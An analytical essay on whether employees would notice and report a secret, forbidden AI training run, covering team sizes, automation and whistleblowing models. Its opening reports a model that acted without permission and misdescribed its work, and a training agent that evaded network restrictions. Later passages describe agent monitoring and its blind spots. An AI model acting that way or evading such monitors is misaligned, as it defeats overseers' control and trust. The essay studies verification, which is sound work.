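On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. In internal tests the model had sometimes continued with a task without asking permission and had not always accurately described what it had done, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, spoke to the Journal on the record, so the company authorised at least part of the disclosure.

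The testers knew about GPT-6.1 Astra, and product and communications staff probably did too, since the launch was only weeks away. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI plans to continue refining the underlying model, so many employees will presumably keep working with it even though the public can't.

Three days before the Journal's report, OpenAI disclosed a training run that outsiders might otherwise never have heard about. On 20 September, an agent in training that was supposed to operate offline got around the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The agent was an internal research model, not GPT-6.1 Astra.

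### The selection problem

People outside OpenAI know about the run of 20 September because something went wrong. A run that causes no incident, leads to no product and does not leak leaves no public trace. The known cases alone therefore can't show how often secrets leak, because calculating that rate also requires the number that stayed secret. Suppose reporters learn about four unreleased models at a lab in one year. The news coverage would be the same whether the lab had five such models, in which case 80% leaked, or 40, in which case 10% did.

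Outsiders can't name every run. On 1 September OpenAI wrote that it was still holding back "some smaller experimental training runs", without giving their number or purpose. Small experiments attract less interest than the next flagship model, so press coverage probably gives a distorted picture of what employees know about ordinary research.

Researchers could avoid part of the problem by starting from releases instead of leaks. They could list every major model that a lab released in a given year and check how many had appeared in the press beforehand, and how early. The list would include models that stayed secret until launch. It would still omit models that the lab never released, which a forbidden run would be more likely to produce.

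The selection problem can also make K look too small. Employees may know about something for a long time without telling a reporter, so the absence of a leak does not mean that few people knew. OpenAI did not disclose an intrusion into its internal messaging system, and the public found out only in July 2024, around the time Fortune published *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024). This is an example of damaging news staying inside a frontier lab for a while, though it concerned an intrusion rather than a training run.

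A more basic difficulty is that commercial secrecy is meant to hide a run from colleagues only temporarily. A lab that intends to sell a model wants to keep its methods from competitors and perhaps surprise them with the launch, but it eventually has to tell its sales staff what they will be selling. Its leaders also have reasons to speak earlier. Altman had to explain why OpenAI was closing Sora, and Fu had good news to share after the poor reception of Llama 4. In August OpenAI was slowing Astra's development under its published framework, which would have been hard to do without telling anyone.

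The leaders of a company breaking an international agreement would have none of these reasons to tell their staff, and no launch would reveal the run to everyone. The cases from 2026 are therefore a reasonable guide to who knows about a flagship model late in its development, but they probably overstate how many people would know about a forbidden run. The closest published precedent is o1, which OpenAI tried to keep from some of its own employees, but press accounts of the access rules do not include the number of people OpenAI allowed to know about it.

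## AI automation and the number of people a run needs

The estimate of 10 to 200 people for a run team comes partly from runs done before AI agents were very useful. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks, such as writing a program, running it and fixing the errors. Labs now use agents heavily to develop new models. If agents replace engineers, a company could carry out a secret run with fewer accomplices, even while it hires thousands of people for other work. The labs have published several measurements of their automation, but these cover code, tasks and hours rather than people.

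### What agents can do on a run

Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Anthropic told the SEC it increasingly relies on its own model, Claude, to write and review code, run experiments, produce and prepare training data, and automatically test models for ability and safety. These tasks cover much of the preparation for a run. The table also includes work during the run itself, but its entries on monitoring, faults and hardware are inferences from the kind of work involved.

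| Part of the work | What agents can take over | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Code and data | Writing and testing programs, generating and filtering training text | Review important changes |
| Small experiments | Launching them and collecting results | Choose which ideas deserve chips |
| Watching the run | Reading metrics, raising alarms, restarting after a crash | Decide whether to stop an expensive run |
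| Diagnosing faults | Searching logs and testing possible causes | Judge whether a fix is safe to apply mid-run |
| Hardware | Finding the failing machine | Replace it |
| Money and chips | Preparing forecasts | Approve spending and take chips from other projects |

Ordinary software already did much of the monitoring by the time Meta trained Llama 3, so agents can't greatly reduce the number of people needed for it. They could reduce staffing more during preparation, and perhaps when engineers have to diagnose puzzling faults. For example, engineers voted on the cause of the GPT-4.5 bug. Agents could have tested every suggestion instead, although some of those tests would have needed chips that the run was using.

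Agents are also getting better at repeating known work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes CORE-Bench, a test in which a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. Repeating a known training recipe is a similar task on a far larger scale, where mistakes cost much more. The research organisation METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours, with a 50% success rate. That is reliable enough for an experiment someone can repeat, but not for leaving 100,000 chips unattended for weeks.

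A company could in principle let an agent approve the spending too, but a board seems unlikely to agree to that for a cluster worth billions of dollars. Somebody would also still have to replace broken machines by hand.

### The labs' own measurements

| Measure | Lab and date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Code contributions that Claude wrote | Anthropic, September 2026 | Over 90% |
| Code per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | Anthropic, July to September 2026 | Over 45 times |
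| AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Anthropic, August 2026 | 26% |
| Agent hours per human hour in research | Anthropic, August 2026 | 19 |
| "Automated research intern" | OpenAI, September 2026 | Reached, by OpenAI's own measurements |
| Successful 4–8 hour agent tasks that needed human intervention | OpenAI, September 2026 | Over half |

The two figures on code come from Anthropic's filing. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that Anthropic did not define a "contribution", which could be a line, a change or a whole set of changes. It also did not say how much of Claude's code goes into use without human corrections. Anthropic acknowledged in the filing that no third party had verified several of its operating metrics. Anthropic sells Claude Code, so a high figure helps it advertise the product.

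The 26% comes from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* defines AL3 as the level where AI "collaborates", doing large portions of a task under close human direction, and AL4 as the level where it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Over 90% of the work Anthropic measured was at AL3 or above in August, and none was at AL5.

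To build the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). It sorted them into 542 categories, some broader than others. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the levels. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method.

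The share at AL4 was below 1% in February. The steep rise probably reflects a real change but may exaggerate the size of that change. If many tasks were just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement in Claude could have raised them all to AL4 by August.

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI defines its automated research intern as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that over half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks needed human intervention. So somebody had to be available for most of these tasks, though perhaps only for a few minutes, and one person could look after several agents at once.

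### More output and more staff

None of these measurements gives the size of a run team, because a company can use higher productivity in two ways:

people needed = amount of work ÷ work per person

If each engineer produces ten times as much, the company can do the same work with a tenth of the engineers, or keep them all and do ten times the work. An earlier staff survey by Anthropic suggests that its employees mostly did more work. They reported spending slightly less time on each type of task and producing considerably more. They also said 27% of their work with Claude was on tasks that nobody would otherwise have done, such as scaling up projects or building nice-to-have tools.

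Anthropic's headcount is further evidence of this. It has grown more than fivefold since the end of 2024. If the number of engineers grew equally fast, the company was adding over 250 times as much code a day by September 2026 as in 2024. A single training run is very unlikely to need that much more code. Most of the increase presumably went into products, extra experiments and internal tools, or came from longer code for the same job.

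Much of the hiring was in sales and other commercial work, so the number of technical staff is a fairer test. Technical employees fell from 61% to 56% of Anthropic's workforce over a year, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, which summarises the company's 2026 report *How Employment is Changing at Anthropic*. If those shares apply to September 2025 and September 2026, the number of technical employees still rose from about 1,200 to about 3,000. These figures are the best available estimate of R for Anthropic, although the company may define "technical" a little differently. Revelio Labs estimated from career profiles that only 29% of Anthropic's staff were in engineering, which would imply a much lower number.

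Agents have therefore not shrunk Anthropic's technical workforce as a whole. They may still have shrunk the team that works on a training run, because cutting a pretraining team from 100 people to 50 would change the technical total by less than 2%. The closest evidence on such teams is an April 2026 survey of managers. About one in three of those in machine learning, and one in five of those in software engineering, reported that AI had led them to cut back on hiring. That suggests slower growth in some of the teams that build models, but not necessarily smaller teams. The survey report's publisher also has a stake in the findings. According to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, two of the report's four authors are economists at Anthropic.

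Human attention limits how far a team can shrink. In interactive sessions, Claude spent about 80% of the time waiting for a person to respond. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review had become the constraint on code at Anthropic, an example of Amdahl's law. According to this law, speeding up part of a process helps only until the remaining parts set the pace. The same reasoning applies to staffing. If agents make a share p of a team's work s times faster, then for the same run

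new team = old team × (1 − p + p/s)

If agents did 80% of a 100-person team's work ten times faster, the team would need 28 people. It would still need 20 if the agents were infinitely fast, and at least 50 if they could help with only half of the work. The published measurements don't give p, the share of the work agents can help with, for a training run. Anthropic's 26% is a poor substitute because it covers all kinds of research and development, people still supervise that work, and agents presumably save time on some of the rest.

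Anthropic's growth is weak evidence about the smallest team that could carry out a secret run. Anthropic had good commercial reasons to use higher productivity for more research and more products, whereas a company hiding a run would rather use it to involve fewer people, and could give up the extra experiments to do so. For a repeat of a known recipe, agents are a reason to favour the lower end of the 10 to 40 range, though they may reduce the need for round-the-clock human cover before they reduce the need for several kinds of expertise.

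### What automation means for whistleblowing and monitoring

Baker and colleagues warn that automation could reduce the number of people needed for AI development and so make personnel-based verification less effective. A simple calculation gives an idea of the size of the effect. If each of n accomplices has an independent chance r of reporting the violation, then

chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

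If each person independently has a 1% chance of making a report, the chance of at least one report is about 63% for a team of 100, 33% for a team of 40, and 10% for a team of 10. The chance could fall more steeply in practice, because a company that needs only ten people can choose the ten it trusts most.

Automation may also make the remaining team more senior. The junior share of Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27% to 9%. Senior people are more likely to understand a whole run, which would make them better witnesses, but they may also have more to lose by speaking out.

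Baker and colleagues qualify their own warning by noting that some people may remain even if agents can do all the engineering. They name organisational leaders, the staff who build and maintain data centres, and people who oversee AI systems in use. These groups would not be equally helpful to inspectors. Leaders may well have ordered the violation, and a technician may know that a single computing job is using all the machines in her hall without knowing what the job is.

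Overseers should know more because they check what the agents do, but a lab may need very few of them. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and automated systems did nearly all of the checking. These systems flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people received only about 50 of the most serious cases. The monitoring looks for dangerous behaviour by agents, so an agent that obediently worked on a forbidden run might never be among those cases.

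The engineers who direct agents can't read all the output of those agents. According to Financial Express, reading everything from interactive Claude sessions could take engineering and research employees 424 hours a week, presumably per person, and a week has only 168 hours. An engineer could therefore be responsible for agents that helped with an undeclared run and see only a summary of their work, though somebody would still have had to give the agents the task.

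Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could require companies to train automated engineers to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A company could remove this behaviour or never add it, but the people involved might report the violation. This safeguard is weaker if two or three engineers are enough to remove the behaviour. An automated engineer, like a human employee, can recognise an undeclared run only if it knows what the company has declared.

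Scher argued in June 2026 that automation would make verification harder because AI systems are trivial to copy and considerably harder to detect than human researchers, especially if they are small enough to run on consumer hardware. But it would also make verification easier in one way, because intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer normative and legal objections than monitoring people does. Inspectors who wanted to read every message an engineer sent would run into privacy law and probably a lot of resentment, while reading an agent's complete log would mainly threaten the company's trade secrets.

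The difficulty of detecting copies of agents matters less for an undeclared run inside a known company than for research in general, because the run still needs a large cluster even if the agents might fit on a few machines. Inspectors could also use monitoring. On Anthropic's most-used platform, an automated monitor already checks all agent actions before they take effect. Inspectors could ask for a similar system that looks for violations, but they would need to make sure the company had no agents running outside it. Scher identifies related problems with using AI to review a company's code. Inspectors would have to confirm that the review happens every time, that nobody can trick the reviewing system, and that the system does not sabotage the check.

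He expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an international agreement takes effect. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes a similar possibility, one of Anthropic's scenarios, in which companies of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, with people still deciding the direction. The share of employees who don't know about the main training run could be close to zero in such a company. But inspectors would have at most 100 employees who could tell them about it, compared with thousands at some of today's labs.

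## How much of a lab's workforce could be unaware of a run

At a lab the size of Anthropic, which had 5,300 employees in September 2026, between 70% and 99% of the workforce could plausibly be unaware of a particular training run. The range is wide because labs don't publish K, the number of employees who know about a run. Any estimate has to start from the jobs people do and what they would learn about the run by doing them.

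### Who would know

The run team probably has between 10 and 200 people, and fewer if it is repeating a known recipe. The people who approve the run also know about it. A large run can cost hundreds of millions of dollars in computing alone, so these people include the chief executive, the heads of research and the managers who lend engineers to the project.

Other employees allocate the chips and money. Someone schedules the run on the cluster, technicians keep the machines working, and finance staff have to assign its large cost to a project. A few lawyers and security staff may learn of the run if it needs a new cloud contract or special access rules. Many of these people might know it only as a codename and a number of chips.

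Some colleagues will work out that a run is under way without being told. A researcher might notice that her experiments have been waiting in the queue all week, or that two engineers have stopped coming to a regular meeting. Later, an internal tool may suddenly give better answers because it is using a new model. This group is the hardest to count, and it could easily be larger than all the others combined.

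Most other employees have no routine need to know. Sales and support staff work with models that customers already have, and most of the legal department deals with matters such as customer contracts and employment. Product staff need to know about a new model only when the company plans to build something with it. About 44% of Anthropic's employees, roughly 2,300 people, are in non-technical jobs. Many technical employees, such as those who build billing systems or phone apps, don't need to know either.

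The table adds up these groups for four imagined runs. Every number in it is an assumption except the headcount of 5,300.

| Who knows | Repeat of a known recipe, closely held | New scale, closely held | New scale, known to neighbouring teams | New scale, widely known among technical staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run team | 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Leaders and managers | 5 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Cluster, data-centre and security staff | 10 | 40 | 80 | 140 |
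| Finance and legal staff | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| Colleagues who hear of it or infer it | 10 | 30 | 250 | 1,150 |
| **K** | **50** | **200** | **500** | **1,500** |
| **Unaware share** | **99%** | **96%** | **91%** | **72%** |

When K is larger, the typical informed person also knows less. If K is 200, the company has deliberately told nearly all of those people, and most would know the run's purpose and rough size. If K is 500, about half are colleagues who may know that a big job has occupied the cluster for weeks but not what it is for. If K is 1,500, most know only that a large run exists. The number who know that the run breaks a rule might be a few dozen in all three cases.

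For a flagship commercial model, even 1,500 is probably too low an estimate of how many employees know about the run by the end of the project, since executives sometimes announce such models to the whole company. For a run that leadership wanted to keep quiet, between 50 and 500 seems more likely, which would leave at least nine in ten employees unaware.

The same K leaves a much smaller share of staff unaware at a small lab. If 200 out of 300 people know about a run, only a third are unaware, and those 100 probably work in the same building as the rest, so K is unlikely to stay at 200 for long.

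When a lab is part of a very large company, the percentage of staff unaware of a run depends mostly on whether it is calculated for the AI unit or the whole company. If the only people who know about a run are 500 of the 3,000 employees in an AI unit, 83% of the unit is unaware of it, and 99.7% of a 150,000-person parent company is.

### Would colleagues notice the missing chips?

K depends most on the guess for how many colleagues infer that the run is happening. That guess depends on how much a large run stands out from the lab's other work, most of which is experiments. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three companies spent on the final runs of their released models with their total spending on computing for research and development (R&D).

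| Company | R&D computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese developers that disclosed their R&D spending when they went public. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of a run by dividing the number of calculations it needed by the number a chip performs in an hour of real use, then multiplying by the chip's hourly rental price. The chip's real-use speed and rental price are uncertain by a factor of about two, so the shares of R&D spending are approximate.

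The rest of the money went to experiments of various sizes, generating training data, and models the companies never released. A researcher who sees a large, unfamiliar job on the cluster therefore has several innocent explanations for it. But the shares measure spending, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending.

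A run's share of a year's computing also understates how conspicuous it was at the time. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, a high-end Nvidia chip, for 90 to 165 days. At around $2 per chip per hour, the midpoints of those ranges give a cost of about $400 million. That is 8% of what OpenAI spent on R&D computing in 2024, but the run took only about four months. If OpenAI spread its spending evenly over the year, the run would have occupied nearly a quarter of its R&D chips while it lasted.

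This calculation is rough because Epoch AI took the spending from press reports about documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. Even if the true share was half as large, many researchers would have noticed the loss.

People inside a lab also compete for chips, as OpenAI's ranking of projects and its closure of Sora suggest. Anyone whose project is denied chips has a reason to ask which project got them. Project leads would probably be the first to ask about a large, unexplained allocation, though they might not get a true answer.

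The argument is much weaker for a run that repeats an old one, because computing budgets have grown fast. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Training GPT-4.5 again at its original cost would take less than 1% of that budget, or 2% to 3% of the company's computing during the four months of the run. Researchers might not notice, but the staff who manage the cluster still would.

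So a K of 50 is believable for a run at a scale the lab reached a couple of years ago, but much less believable for the largest run it has attempted. An international limit on training might apply to runs of both kinds.

A culture of secrecy also makes missing chips less informative. In *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, host Nathan Labenz recalled a former OpenAI employee writing that he often couldn't tell the person next to him what he was working on, and that person couldn't tell him either. Employees who are used to this may see an unexplained project as normal.

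### Why the number matters more than the share

For inspectors who are waiting for someone to come forward, K is more important than the unaware share. The earlier formula for the chance of a report from a group of accomplices can be extended to a period of time. If each informed person has an independent chance p of disclosing the run in any one year, the expected number of disclosures over t years is p × K × t, and

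chance of at least one disclosure = 1 − exp(−pKt)

The formula does not include the headcount N, so a company could hire 5,000 salespeople and greatly raise its unaware share without changing the chance that somebody reports the run. The table assumes p is 0.1% and t is one year.

| Organisation | N | K | Unaware share | Chance of a disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small lab | 300 | 200 | 33% | 18% |
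| Large lab | 5,300 | 50 | 99% | 5% |
| Large lab | 5,300 | 200 | 96% | 18% |
| Large lab | 5,300 | 500 | 91% | 39% |
| Very large group | 150,000 | 500 | 99.7% | 39% |

As K rises from 50 to 500, the unaware share at the large lab falls only from 99% to 91%, while the chance of a disclosure becomes about eight times as high. The group with the highest unaware share is also one of the two most likely to see a disclosure. The unaware share is still the right number for inspectors who pick interviewees at random.

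A year is long for a training run. If the run takes four months, the chance of a disclosure before it ends is about 15% when K is 500 and less than 2% when K is 50. A later report could still lead to penalties, but the company would already have the model.

### Grimes's estimate of p

The value of 0.1% is an assumption, and the best-known attempt to estimate p from real cases gives lower numbers. The physicist David Robert Grimes wanted to test whether large conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, could stay secret. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, started from the chance that at least one member of a group of K people gives the secret away in a year:

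φ = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

He then treated φ as the average number of fatal leaks per year, so that the chance of exposure after t years is

L = 1 − exp(−φt)

For a small group, Grimes's formula gives nearly the same result as the simpler one, because φ is almost equal to p × K. For a K of 500 and a p of 0.1%, Grimes's formula gives 33% and the simpler one gives 39%. Because φ can never exceed 1, his formula never gives more than 63% for a single year, however many people know the secret. The simpler formula seems more natural, since two people can leak independently in the same year.

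Grimes estimated p from three exposed secrets, assuming that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time each one came out.

| Secret | People involved, at most | Years until exposure | Lowest p per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 1 in 240,000 |
| Tuskegee study, which withheld treatment for syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 1 in 240,000 |
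| Flawed forensic tests at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 1 in 4,000 |

The first two estimates are probably far too low, because Grimes deliberately counted too many people in order to be as generous as possible to the conspirators. The 30,000 figure is the NSA's entire staff, and most of them presumably knew nothing about the programme. He divided by something closer to N when he needed K. If 3,000 people knew, p would be ten times as high, so the lowest estimates are a poor guide to a training run.

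The FBI figure deserves more weight because it comes from a much smaller and more specialised group, though Grimes still used a modern count of all forensic staff. An assumed p of 0.1% is about four times the FBI figure. The next table shows how much the choice of p matters over one year.

| K | p = 1 in 240,000 | p = 1 in 4,000 | p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02% | 1% | 5% |
| 200 | 0.1% | 5% | 18% |
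| 500 | 0.2% | 12% | 39% |
| 1,500 | 0.6% | 31% | 78% |

Under Grimes's highest estimate, inspectors would probably wait years for a report even if 500 people knew. No value in the table makes disclosure likely within a year when K is 50.

Grimes soon had to correct how his model handled groups of changing size. In the first version, the chance that a secret had already come out could fall as the people who knew it died, which is impossible because a past leak can't be undone. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaced φt with the sum of φ over time. His conclusions about groups of constant size did not change.

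The corrected version is the right one for a training run because K, the number of people who know about it, usually grows. The equivalent change to the simpler formula is to replace K × t with the total person-years of knowledge. If 50 people know about a run for two months and 500 know for the next two, the total is about 92 person-years, and the chance of a disclosure at 0.1% per person-year is about 9%. Using the final K of 500 for all four months would give 15%.

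### Objections to the formula

Grimes had only three cases, all of them secrets that came out. If many other secrets never did, the true p is lower than these cases suggest. He acknowledged this bias but thought that his inflated group sizes more than made up for it. That may be right for the NSA and Tuskegee, but it is less convincing for the FBI, where his count was closer to the number of people involved.

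A more serious problem is that colleagues don't decide independently. They have the same bosses and lawyers, and they hear the same justification for the company's actions. Suppose p is 0.2% at half of all companies and zero at the other half, where everyone is convinced that the run is right. The average is still 0.1%, but for a K of 500 the chance of a disclosure falls from 39% to 32%. For a K of 5,000, it falls from over 99% to 50%, and informing more people can't raise it above that, because nobody at half of the companies would disclose.

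In a later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, Grimes described the process as memoryless, meaning that the chance of a leak next month does not depend on how long the secret has lasted. That seems doubtful for a training run, because staff may become more worried as they see what a model can do, or they may get used to the project.

A small K can reduce the chance of a disclosure because fewer people know about the run and because people chosen for their loyalty probably have a lower p. A group of 50 with a p of 0.02% has a 1% chance of a disclosure in a year. Grimes accepted that p varies with how invested people are in the secret, and suggested that future models could simulate people with different characters and relationships.

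A legal ban might strengthen this effect. Scher informally expects that criminalising frontier research would cut the amount of such research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. The people who continued would be unusually willing to break the law, and so unlikely to become whistleblowers. But a cluster engineer who had never agreed to take part would have a much clearer reason to report them than she has today.

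Grimes's p also covers accidental leaks, which loyalty can't prevent. But a document left on a train might reach a journalist, or nobody, rather than an inspector.

The FBI case shows a different gap between the model and reality, because the FBI had a willing insider for about six years before the public found out. Frederic Whitehurst, the scientist who exposed the flawed tests, wrote several hundred letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997, and they ignored him. For the formula to be useful, p has to be the chance that someone speaks up and reaches a person who will act on the report.

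### Would employees report, and do they know how?

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit in Berlin, has run an anonymous survey of people at frontier labs on this question. Its founder, Karl Koch, described the first results to The Cognitive Revolution in 2025. AIWI sent a separate link to people at each company through its own network and also published an open call.

| Question | Result |
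|---|---|
| Confidence in their own ability to judge a risk | About half had little |
| Confidence that a government would understand or act on their concern | None had much |
| Knowledge of organisations that support whistleblowers | Over 90% could not name one |
| Knowledge of their company's whistleblowing policy, where the company claimed to have one | 55% didn't know it existed or where to find it |

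Most respondents had also received no training on how to report a concern. These answers suggest that p is low now, partly for reasons that have little to do with loyalty. An employee who discovers a forbidden run but doubts her own judgement and doesn't know whom to call may well do nothing. An agreement that gave every employee the name of an inspector would remove at least one of these obstacles.

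The percentages are tentative because the survey was still open when Koch described it, and he gave no numbers of people. Employees who answer a whistleblowing charity's survey may also be more worried than their colleagues, or better informed about reporting. If they are better informed, ignorance of reporting is more common among all employees than the percentages suggest.

A newer survey by AIWI and Coventry University may give firmer answers. It is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and includes trivial questions about the industry that outsiders would probably get wrong.

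Some respondents to the first survey explained why they distrusted their employer's reporting channels. One expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination", according to AIWI's campaign page *AI Companies*. Another felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedure. AIWI also cites a former insider who said that managers automatically learned which employees had attended training on internal whistleblowing.

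Yet most whistleblowers go to their employer first. The SEC, which rewards people who report financial misconduct, said in 2021 that three-quarters of the people it had rewarded had first tried to solve the problem internally. At an AI lab, going to the employer first would delay any report to the inspectors and reveal to the company who is unhappy.

Money is another reason to stay silent. OpenAI can dismiss most of its staff at will, and Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that they could lose lucrative future payouts. Reports also go through OpenAI's legal team, which would have to defend the company against those reports.

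Labenz tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release, thought the safety testing was inadequate, and took his concerns to the company's board. OpenAI removed him from the testing programme, but he had less to lose than an employee because he was an outsider with no salary or shares at stake. Inspectors who spoke only to employees would miss people like him.

Koch thought perhaps a few thousand people worldwide were close enough to the core work to spot the most serious problems. When Labenz asked how many would ever be in a position to speak out, Koch guessed it could be dozens. If that meant 36 people out of 3,000 over five years, p would be about 0.24% a year. This figure is a guess based on Koch's guess, and it covers every kind of serious concern, but it suggests that an assumed p of 0.1% is not absurdly high.

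Many more employees are willing to express an opinion. Over 1,100 lab employees had reportedly signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" when it launched in July 2026. Signing a letter with a thousand other people is much safer than reporting your employer alone, and it reveals no secret, so the number of signatories is no guide to p. It is better evidence that lab employees don't all think alike. The worst case for the formula would be if they did. If 5% of a lab's staff had signed and the informed group were typical of the lab, an informed group of 200 (K = 200) would include about ten signatories. A group chosen for loyalty would probably include fewer.

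### Regular contact and staffing checks

Only the product of p and K matters in the formula, so raising either by the same factor has the same effect. If inspectors could raise p from 0.1% to 1%, the chance of a disclosure within a year from a group of 50 would rise from 5% to 39%, the same as if 500 people had known with p still at 0.1%. Inspectors can't make a company tell more people about a run, so most of the proposals in Baker and colleagues' appendix on whistleblower programmes are meant to raise p.

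Their main proposal, regular staff visits to an office that the inspectors control, would address several of the obstacles in AIWI's survey. Every visitor would know whom to tell and have an appointment to do it.

Baker and colleagues also describe a simple way for employees to check the company's declarations during a visit without exposing trade secrets. The company loads a personal computer with information such as its training code and how it divides computing power among its projects. The employee reads the parts that concern her own work. A representative of each side is in the room, but neither can see the screen. The inspectors take away only a cryptographic hash, a short code that identifies the data, which lets them confirm that the company showed the employee the same declarations it gave them.

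A researcher who had lost half her chips for four months could look up where the company said they had gone. Anyone whose experience contradicts a declaration is a useful witness for this kind of check, and there could be far more than K such people.

The method works only if the right employees come. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the number of people declared for a role with the norm and checking whether each of them has the knowledge the role requires. They add that if a company sent an incomplete group, or people pretending to hold a job, those people could report the deception. A false staff list would therefore increase the number of people with something to report.

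Inspectors would first have to decide how many staff is normal, and the known figures for pretraining range from just over 40 to 200. That range is so wide that a company declaring 60 people instead of 90 would not stand out. Automation will also make old figures less reliable. The best comparison may be the same company's earlier declared runs, because they reflect its own tools and way of dividing up the work.

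Inspectors may find it easier to meet every employee than to work out who was in the informed group. Baker and colleagues consider this impractical for companies such as the chipmaker TSMC and the cloud provider AWS, which have around 100,000 employees each, but a frontier lab is much smaller. If each of 5,300 employees met an inspector twice a year for 20 minutes, the meetings would take about 3,500 hours a year, roughly the working time of two inspectors. The company would lose the same number of hours, plus travel time, but this would cost little compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars spent on a run. But twice a year is too infrequent for a four-month run, so inspectors might want to meet cluster staff and researchers every month.

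Scher considers closer contact, with auditors working full-time inside the lab. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An auditor in the building every day could hear about missing chips or reassigned engineers the way colleagues do.

Rewards could raise p further. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects because of their reports, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010, according to Scher. A reward for reporting a forbidden run would have to outweigh the value of the shares that many lab employees own. It could also encourage false accusations, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when other evidence confirms the report.

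Companies would want limits on this. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides agree in advance on what inspectors may ask, and that employees be allowed to disclose very little information. An employee could then tell her employer if an inspector pressed her for technical secrets. The limits might make companies more willing to accept the visits, but inspectors would get only short answers and would have to follow them up by other means.

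Nobody knows how much these measures would raise p at an AI lab, but a trial could test part of the system. A lab could run a legitimate project under its normal access rules, let inspectors make their usual visits, and then count how many employees knew about the project and how many noticed a mismatch in the declarations. The trial would also produce the first real measurement of K.
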